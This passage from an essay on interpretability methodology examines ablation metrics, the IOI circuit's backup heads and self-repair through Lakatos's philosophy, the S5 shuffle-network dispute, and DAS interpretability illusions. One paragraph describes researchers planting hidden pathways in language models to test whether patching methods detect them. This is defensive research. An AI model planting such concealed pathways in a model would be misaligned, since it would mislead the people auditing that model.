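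The average divergence was 5.15. The worst was 14.64, on the ordinary-looking sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The other four involved a basketball, so this explanation is tentative.

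The corrupted sentences often mentioned a different object and place, whereas the originals had differed only in the names. A defender could call this unfair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the account gives the object and place no role, so changing them shouldn't matter. They also repeated the test with matching objects and places. The circuit did better on average, but its worst result was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

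Another circuit, which completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, matched the model much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer was the same as the model's.

Zhang and colleagues looked at a different group of prompts, those that GPT-2 small itself gets wrong. The model chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 prompts. An explanation of its behavior should cover these errors too. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit matched the model on more than 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other 84.8% of the model's errors, the circuit chose the right name. The average score of 0.956 hardly reflects this mismatch, because the model is wrong on less than 1% of prompts.

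Resampling made the circuit look worse on one measure and better on another. Its average score fell to 0.644, but it reproduced more of the model's mistakes (40.6%). The improvement may be partly accidental, since the circuit also matched fewer of the model's right answers (91.2%), and with only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes will sometimes make the same ones as the model.

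Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the circuit was missing and restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts under mean ablation, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced a median of 29.3% of the mistakes.

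The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed. In these cases, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name in 107 of the 137. This supports the suspicion that the object matters, although it doesn't show that romance in particular does. The object affects the choice of name through heads that the original circuit left out, so the unusualness of those sentences is a weak excuse for the IOI circuit's worst results.

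### Different circuits that do the same job

Changing the dataset can also suggest a difference that isn't there. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should output "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. For each frequency level, they ran ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections one at a time if the output hardly changes without them.

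The circuits for rare and common words differed, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. From these results, a researcher could easily have described a special mechanism for rare words.

Makou and colleagues tested that idea by adding the connections that ACDC had selected for only one frequency level to the connections shared by all levels. If these extra connections served a special mechanism, they should have helped mainly at their own level, but they helped 81% to 97% as much at the other levels. Only 1% to 2% of them reappeared when the team repeated the search with new words of the same frequency. The team also built a model that used different parts under two different rules, and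 the same tests detected the difference.

Mahale's circuits, by contrast, were not interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce. The results may differ because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method and let circuit size vary enormously. Changing the words may alter which connections a search returns without altering what they do, while changing the method may alter both. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different models and tasks.

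The copying study also found a much larger gap between ablating heads and ablating connections. Its lenient test keeps all the outgoing connections of any part that has at least one in the circuit, while its strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test than under the strict one.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

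A metric can be sensitive and still rank circuits correctly, which may be all a researcher needs to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores do this. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same automatic method and checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. For the task about years, they counted valid completions instead of matches with the model's answers.

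Across four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit often scored higher. How often this happened depended heavily on the choice of ablation and little on the choice of metric.

| Metric | Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Resampled | 18.0% |
| Logit difference | Resampled | 16.4% |
| Probability difference | Resampled | 17.6% |
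| KL divergence | Mean | 27.6% |
| KL divergence | Zero | 41.2% |

The comparison behind these figures favors resampling over mean and zero ablation, because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better. The reversals under resampling were also mostly between circuits that performed similarly. The worse circuit typically gave the model's answer one or two percentage points less often, and the test used only 100 prompts per task. But in a related experiment, where the team built circuits by replacing some parts of published circuits with parts from outside them, the gap was at least five points in about one in nine reversals under resampling.

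The three metrics also shared many of their mistakes. In 1,354 of about 16,000 comparisons between the automatically found circuits, the worse circuit scored higher on all three. Agreement among the metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are computed from the same ablated runs.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the unfamiliar inputs that ablation sends to the parts of the model it leaves in place. One circuit may perform better on these inputs than another without being closer to how the model normally works. To test this, they took 100 persistent reversals, in which the worse circuit had scored higher, and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair of circuits, so the experiment shows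 that altered inputs can cause a wrong ranking but not how often they do.

### The same sensitivity weakens a pass

Anyone defending a circuit that has failed one test can therefore argue that the ablation disturbed the circuit, that resampling pushed the model towards a wrong name, or that a particular connection matters only under zero ablation. Each is a respectable excuse, since experiments in this literature support it.

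But each of these excuses also applies to successes. A defender who uses Miller and colleagues' results to dismiss the IOI circuit's low score of 0.644 as a possible accident of resampling needs a separate reason to keep its high score of 87%, which might be an accident of averaging.

An invented example gives an idea of how much the choice of ablation method matters. Suppose five methods look equally reasonable and their results are independent. A true account of a circuit passes under each method with probability 0.8, and a false one with probability 0.3.

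| Reported result | Chance if the account is true | Chance if it is false | What the report is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a method chosen in advance | 80% | 30% | 2.7 to 1 for the account |
| Passes at least one of five | 99.97% | 83% | 1.2 to 1 for the account |
| Fails a method chosen in advance | 20% | 70% | 3.5 to 1 against it |
| Fails at least one of five | 67% | 99.8% | 1.5 to 1 against it |

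A defender who tries all five methods and reports one success has shown almost nothing, since a false account would pass at least one of them 83% of the time. A critic who reports one failure out of five has shown little more. Real ablation methods are not independent, so selective reporting would weaken the evidence less in practice, but it would still do so for both sides.

Sometimes the claim determines how it should be tested. Miller and colleagues hold that a circuit described as a set of connections should be tested by ablating connections, and at particular token positions if it specifies them. By that rule, the result well over 100% counts against the IOI circuit as described, whatever the more lenient test on whole heads shows. There is no such rule for choosing between averaging and resampling, so the low score under resampling limits what Wang and colleagues can claim but doesn't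 refute what they measured.

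## When does a repair improve an account, and when does it only protect it?

A researcher who blames a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption must replace that assumption with another. Sometimes the new assumption leads to a discovery about the model, and sometimes it only stops the failure from counting against the account. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed telling these cases apart by looking at what the repaired account predicts. The IOI circuit is a good example to apply this to, because Wang and colleagues repaired their account of it in 2022 and other researchers have been testing the repair ever since.

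### Lakatos's test

Popper allowed a theory's defenders to add an assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. He meant this rule to exclude ad hoc repairs, which are assumptions added only to explain away a failure. "An unknown factor cancelled the effect this time" breaks the rule because it explains away the failure without ruling anything out.

Lakatos judges whole research programmes instead of single theories, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls a radical revision of Popper's. A programme has a core of claims that its supporters won't give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos accepts a changed theory only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content", meaning that it makes predictions the old version didn't and some of them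 come true. He calls a programme progressive if its changes meet this standard, and degenerating if they only accommodate failed predictions. Science-Education-Research's *A Model of Science* adds that a change has to fit the programme's own logic, so attaching an unrelated truth to a failing theory doesn't help it.

By this standard, proposing Neptune was a progressive repair, because astronomers found the planet roughly where the calculation put it. Proposing Vulcan also made a new prediction, but the prediction was false. Redwood Research's decision to exempt four heads from scrubbing was a worse repair than either, because it raised the induction-head account's score by making the account predict less.

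The test is hard to apply early. One of Lakatos's examples is the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, which looked like a poor excuse for most of a century, until physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes whose weights are close to whole numbers. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use the test to decide when to give up. That seems right, but we can still use it to judge how a repair is doing so far.

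### The dropout guess

Removing the name movers had reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching without those heads and picked out the eight that now had the most direct influence. They called these the backup name movers. They guessed that the model had them because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way might learn not to depend on any one part.

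At that point the repair had no independent support, since the eight heads were chosen to fit the failure. But it was specific enough to be proved wrong. If dropout causes the compensation, models trained without it shouldn't compensate. And if the eight heads take over, preventing them from responding should produce the damage that was missing before.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) contradicted the dropout guess less than a year later in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any form of dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a particular athlete plays. They resample-ablated one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's top answer. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. In the middle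 layers, where the effect was strongest, such changes restored about 70% of what the ablation removed.

McGrath and colleagues say that compensation in a model trained without dropout disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does disprove the general version, in which compensation requires dropout. Dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which is a different model doing a different task. But since models can compensate without dropout, there is little reason to think that dropout explains the IOI case, and anyone who still claims that it does needs to offer a new prediction.

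They suggest instead that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, and that this "natural dropout" rewards robustness. They call this conjecture and don't test it. Popper would probably have preferred the original guess, because it was tested and refuted.

### Do the eight heads take over?

The other half of the repair was properly tested later, in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). That study removed the name movers and then held the eight backup heads at the outputs they have in the intact model, so that they couldn't change in response.

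On their prompts, the logit difference was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the name movers. Freezing the backup heads lowered it by a further 0.57, and this effect grew as the team removed more of the name movers. So the backup heads do provide part of the compensation, as the repair predicted. However, with the name movers removed and their supposed replacements frozen, the logit difference is still about 1.7, two thirds of the original, so other components must also contribute.

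Gong and colleagues also looked for backups without using the published list. They measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the name movers were removed, and ranked the heads by that growth. A randomly chosen head from the published eight ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, this fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The published heads therefore tend to matter more specifically when the name movers are removed, but the list may not be the best one. Freezing the top eight heads from the new ranking caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the published eight and 0.27 for random heads, though the results for random heads varied widely.

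In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head helps the model, first with the name movers in place and then without them, replacing outputs with those from sentences about three unrelated people.

| Head | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 |
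| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 (backups) | about the same in both cases | about the same in both cases |

Two more of the backup heads, 10.6 and 11.9, grew by 0.10 and 0.07. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly changed, and these are three of the four that had initially looked most like ordinary name movers. Head 9.0 couldn't have responded, because two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one, and their output reaches only later layers.

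The mistake probably arose because Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads with the most influence after the knockout, rather than heads whose influence had grown. A head that was already copying names before the knockout would also meet that criterion.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had already given another reason to doubt the name "backup". On general text, these heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. They admit that this is speculative and that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

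The claim that eight heads take over is therefore false as stated. Some of them do, but at least three don't, and the compensation also has other sources. I still think the repair was progressive, because it produced a new prediction that was partly right, and naming the heads made it possible to find out which ones don't take over.

### Suppression and rescaling

Another source is the pair of negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does in general. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" only because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

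In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary". Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to suppress, so the logit difference recovers a little without any head taking over the copying. McDougall and colleagues added up how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after the name movers were removed, and found that the two negative heads supplied 39% of the total.

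This explanation does very well on Lakatos's test, because it turns an oddity in one task into a prediction about all text. If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, this should be visible in its weights. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The team then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. A later reproducibility study, *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, also attributes the behaviour of heads that favour factual answers to general copy suppression.

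The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues expected the predicted name to be the signal that controls this, but removing it had little effect on most of the backup heads. The researchers don't know what those heads respond to instead.

Some compensation comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the logits, rather than from later heads or MLPs. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits are scaled up.

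Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on general text in several models. A head's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the score falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They say that layer normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair, but their calculation divides by the head's direct effect, not by the total self-repair. In the example, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. They warn that the figure shows only that the effect exists and is sizeable, so it shouldn't be quoted as a precise share.

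Normalisation doesn't explain away the backup heads in IOI. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the heads kept about 80% of their growth and stood out from the other heads even more clearly.

### Was anything ever switched on?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does have one. On their view, the parts that seem to compensate, which they call counterweights, were already opposing the removed part, and ablation only takes away what they were opposing.

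To test this, they varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and those for its false counterpart. Their dose λ is 1 when the neurons have their normal values, 0 halfway between the two, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite answer. For a later part of the model, they predict a straight line:

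contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution at the halfway point, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A hypothetical part with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 normally, 0.2 at the halfway point and 0.7 at full reversal. Someone who deleted the signal would see the part go from hurting to helping and might call it a backup, although the part itself had not changed. A true backup would do nothing until the signal was nearly gone, and then its contribution would rise.

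Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at ½ and −½. The lines were off by a median of 9% of each part's range. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The prediction was new and successful, but fairly safe, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Ahmad and colleagues concede that other smooth curves might have fitted as well.

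In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This fits heads 10.7 and 11.2 in the table above, which hurt the model's performance until the name movers are removed. But the other three heads did not follow the law, and the detailed evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, so it is too early to say that self-repair has one explanation. If the idea is right, though, "take over" was the wrong description even for the heads that do compensate.

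### A failure without a repair

Wang and colleagues also reported a failure that they didn't try to explain. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, then removing some heads from the circuit should have the same effect as removing them from the whole model. For a set K of heads in the circuit, they measured the gap:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is again the average logit difference of the circuit C or the full model M. When they chose K at random, or removed a whole class of heads, the gaps were small. They then built up K one head at a time, always looking for a larger gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.)

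The deliberately naive circuit had similarly large gaps under this search. So the full circuit had no clear advantage on the hardest test, although it did on the easier versions. The sets found by the search usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

Redundancy is a likely cause. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a circuit is incomplete if it contains only one of two parts that can each produce a result, because knocking out that part disables the circuit but not the model. Gong and colleagues reduced one such gap from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding eight heads from their ranking to a circuit without backups, compared with 0.30 for the published circuit. But they measured this gap only after removing the name movers, so we can't tell whether the gap of 3.09 would shrink too.

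The heads outside the circuit matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The remaining heads therefore push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. If K is the whole circuit, the gap is about 1.07, and finding it requires no search over other choices of K.

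Leaving a failure unexplained doesn't make a research programme degenerating in Lakatos's sense, because he expected every programme to have unsolved problems. Admitting the gap is better than offering an excuse that predicts nothing, but researchers shouldn't call the circuit complete while the gap remains.

### Repeating the other name

The account's best new prediction, that repeating "Mary" as well as "John" would mislead the model, has nothing to do with backup heads. The model made errors 23% of the time when an extra sentence repeated "Mary", but only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

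This success supports the core of the account, but it shouldn't count as evidence for the repair, because the prediction would be the same without backup heads. Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

They tested only the full model on these sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) also tested the circuit, and added prompts in which "Mary" appears three times. The stated algorithm should fail on both kinds of prompt, but the circuit's performance hardly dropped, and it did better than the full model.

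| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with restored paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

*Average logit differences.*

Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's apparent success on the new prompts to the ablation, which knocks out every path outside the circuit. In the original circuit, the duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original sentences. On the new prompts, the knockout therefore hides the repetition of "Mary", so the experimenters have unintentionally supplied the name to avoid.

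This explanation predicts that restoring the paths from the repeated "Mary" should make the circuit perform worse and bring it closer to the model. The circuit did get worse, as the last column shows. With three Marys, its distance from the model shrank from 1.95 to 0.25. With two, the distance shrank only from 0.60 to 0.50, because the circuit went from performing better than the model to performing worse than it. Attention patterns also support the explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", while in the original circuit it attends much more to "John".

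So the explanation of the circuit's surprising score is progressive, but it doesn't support the three-step algorithm. The full model still tends to choose "Mary" when both names are repeated, and restoring the paths doesn't explain how it does so. Nainani and colleagues found one clue. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", and head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. They leave the details to later work.

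They also conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because all 26 heads are still in use on the new prompts. The heads do generalise, but the algorithm they were supposed to carry out does not. Counting the reuse of the heads as a success for the algorithm would protect the account without improving it.

| Failed prediction | Repair | New prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the name movers ruins performance | Eight backup heads take over | Freezing them restores the damage | Partly true; at least three of the eight don't respond |
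| Same | Dropout caused the compensation | No compensation without dropout | False |
| Same | Negative heads have less to suppress | They suppress copying in ordinary text | True for most of head 10.7's effect |
| Same | Counterweights were active all along | Contributions change in a straight line | True for most parts tested, including seven of ten IOI heads |
| The circuit matches the model whichever of its heads are removed | None | None | Gaps of up to 3.09 remain |
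| The circuit fails when both names are repeated | The knockout hid the repeated "Mary" | Restoring its paths brings the circuit closer to the model | True, clearly with three Marys and barely with two |

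## When two accounts conflict, can an experiment decide between them?

Sometimes two teams study the same network, or the same experiment, and reach conclusions that can't both be true. Three such disputes have been hard to settle by experiment, either because the results fitted both accounts or because one side rejected an assumption behind the test.

### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

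Shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. The 120 possible shuffles, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S₅. Researchers have trained small networks with one hidden layer to take in two shuffles and output the combined one. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, and mathematicians understand the task completely, so it looks easy to find out which algorithm a network uses.

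Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. It is possible to assign a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network does three things:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined shuffle.
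3. For each of the 120 possible answers c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest for the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel out.

The evidence for the account looked strong. Two patterns derived from it explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that matched ρ(ab) for the main set of matrices, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

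In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task. They found no matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each matrix is the number 1 or −1. In their account, the neurons track where cards go.

One neuron, for example, checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position k, and the second moves the card in position m to position 5. The card that started in position 1 reaches position 5 only if k = m. As k goes from 1 to 5, the neuron assigns the first shuffle 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and as m goes from 1 to 5, it assigns the second shuffle −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when k = m, so any other total means that the card did not reach position 5. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions,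 and checking all of them is enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that move a given card to a given position form a coset, and other neurons use more complicated cosets.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. If the network counts how many cosets two shuffles share, its output scores will correlate with the diagonal sums in step 3, even though it never multiplies matrices. They couldn't reproduce the rest, which was evidence about the look-up tables and the multiplication itself. In effect, they blamed the assumption that a network whose activations match the entries of certain matrices must be multiplying those matrices.

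One of their experiments changed the function that the hidden neurons apply to their totals. The original function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero, so a neuron misses about half the cases in which the card went elsewhere. Taking the absolute value instead would catch them all, so if the coset account is right, this change should improve the network. The average loss did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account neither predicts this improvement nor rules it out, because it doesn't specify how the neurons do the multiplication.

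### Turning the accounts into guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams were partly right. In every network they examined, the neurons matched matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and responded identically to all the shuffles in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. But neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together.

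In the new account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. The 4 × 4 matrices that the networks use most often rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, in the same way that a shuffle rearranges five cards. Each hidden neuron handles one pair of vectors, so a full circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has this form exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier teams noticed.

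The new account also explained why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The set learned less often needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

To evaluate the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a trained network. Such a program works in four steps:

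1. Build an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
2. Work out how far it scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Work out the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the lead is bigger than the possible reduction.

If the idealized network's lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must get that pair right. If it could reduce the lead by as much as 8, a correct answer isn't guaranteed. A false account can't produce a false guarantee, because step 3 uses the real network's weights, but it will probably produce a low guaranteed accuracy. The program also has to be faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, which would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network.

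| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | |

The average guarantee is 50.4% because the guarantee is near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the failures had identifiable causes, such as neurons missing for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

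Wu and colleagues warn against reading the 0% for the coset account as a refutation. The account leaves many details unspecified, including how the network selects among many possible sets of weights, and their program assumed the worst case for these details. They accept that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high guarantee is much more informative because it is a mathematical proof about the real network and doesn't depend on auxiliary assumptions about an ablation.

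They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the results went in the same direction. The success of the original interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although their failure could have been strong evidence against it.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this dispute, and attribute it to experimental methods that made the two papers impossible to compare. That seems wrong, since Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier set-up. Both accounts were incomplete, and a more detailed one settled most of the dispute by explaining why each team had seen what it saw.

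### A patch that works through an unused pathway

A network may spread one piece of information across many neurons, so researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction in which patching changes the output as an account predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the model normally never uses.

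Suppose that a layer produces two numbers for each IOI sentence. The first is 1 if Mary comes before John and −1 if John comes before Mary, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the task, and the later layers get the order of the names from somewhere else.

A researcher now patches from a sentence with Mary first, (1, 0), into one with John first, (−1, 0). For a direction v of length 1, the patch changes the activation to:

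patched = old + (v · new − v · old) v

"New" is the activation from the other sentence. If v is the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the difference in brackets is √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0).

| Direction | Patched activation | Effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None, because they ignore the first number |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None, because the second number is still 0 |
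| Diagonal | (0, 1) | They respond to the second number, which is now 1 |

The diagonal patch works because the first number differs between the sentences and the second can affect the output, although neither number does both. The patch produces (0, 1), which never occurs when the model runs normally. If this change happens to push the model towards the other name, the researcher will probably conclude that the layer stores the order of the names.

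Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction in each of two places. The first was an MLP that sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and has no important role in the IOI circuit. The second was the residual stream just after that MLP, which has to carry the signal about name order. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weights ignore (for the residual stream, the part that the name movers ignore) and repeated the patch.

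| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Model chose the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP were passing on the order of the names, patching all of it should have lowered the logit difference, but the patch raised it slightly. Removing the ignored part of the single direction also removed most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so Makelov and colleagues reject only the assumption that a successful patch is enough to show that the model uses the patched direction, not DAS itself. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights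 with random ones, which can't contain anything the model has learned.

### The reply

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They got almost the same results as Makelov et al. for GPT-2 small but argued that the problem was the test used to detect illusions rather than the patching method.

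Wu and colleagues' main objection uses a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its hidden layer holds the numbers (x, 0, x), and its output, twice the second number plus the third, equals x. The third number plainly carries the input to the output. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third number's direction that the output weights ignore, the patch raised the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original change. They concluded that the test for illusions rejects even a direction that everyone accepts as genuine.

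This calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a length of 1, but the reply uses a shorter one. A footnote in the reply suggests that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse, but with a length of 1 the patch gives 5 again and the genuine direction passes. The supposedly illusory diagonal also passes, though, because in a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same remaining part. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already called the labels in this example artificial, since rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the genuine one.

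Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the patch's effect by the change in logit difference. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, so they think DAS failed to find anything there. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of an answer moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That can happen, but it isn't typical of this task. On a sentence with a logit difference of 3.5, a fall of 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues reasonably treat this as a large effect for one component.

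The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful patch is evidence for. A successful patch establishes that changing a direction changes the output, whether or not the pathway was in use before, but it isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take this view of abnormal activations in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that several common methods produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and argued that how much harm this does depends on the claim being tested. Christopher Potts is an author of both this paper and the reply, so the two sides may disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

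Experiments can help to show how often unused pathways mislead researchers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which patches depended on them.

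In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she". Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. These pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81% to 100% of successful patches. Measuring how unusual the patched activation was did not help find these cases, and the two simplest distance measures did worse than chance on this task in every model.

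The danger is therefore real if such pathways exist. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30% in one subject-verb agreement test that barred DAS from using the directions known to carry the information. These figures may be too low, because the check often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of activations is abnormal.

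### Where is a fact stored, and where should one edit it?

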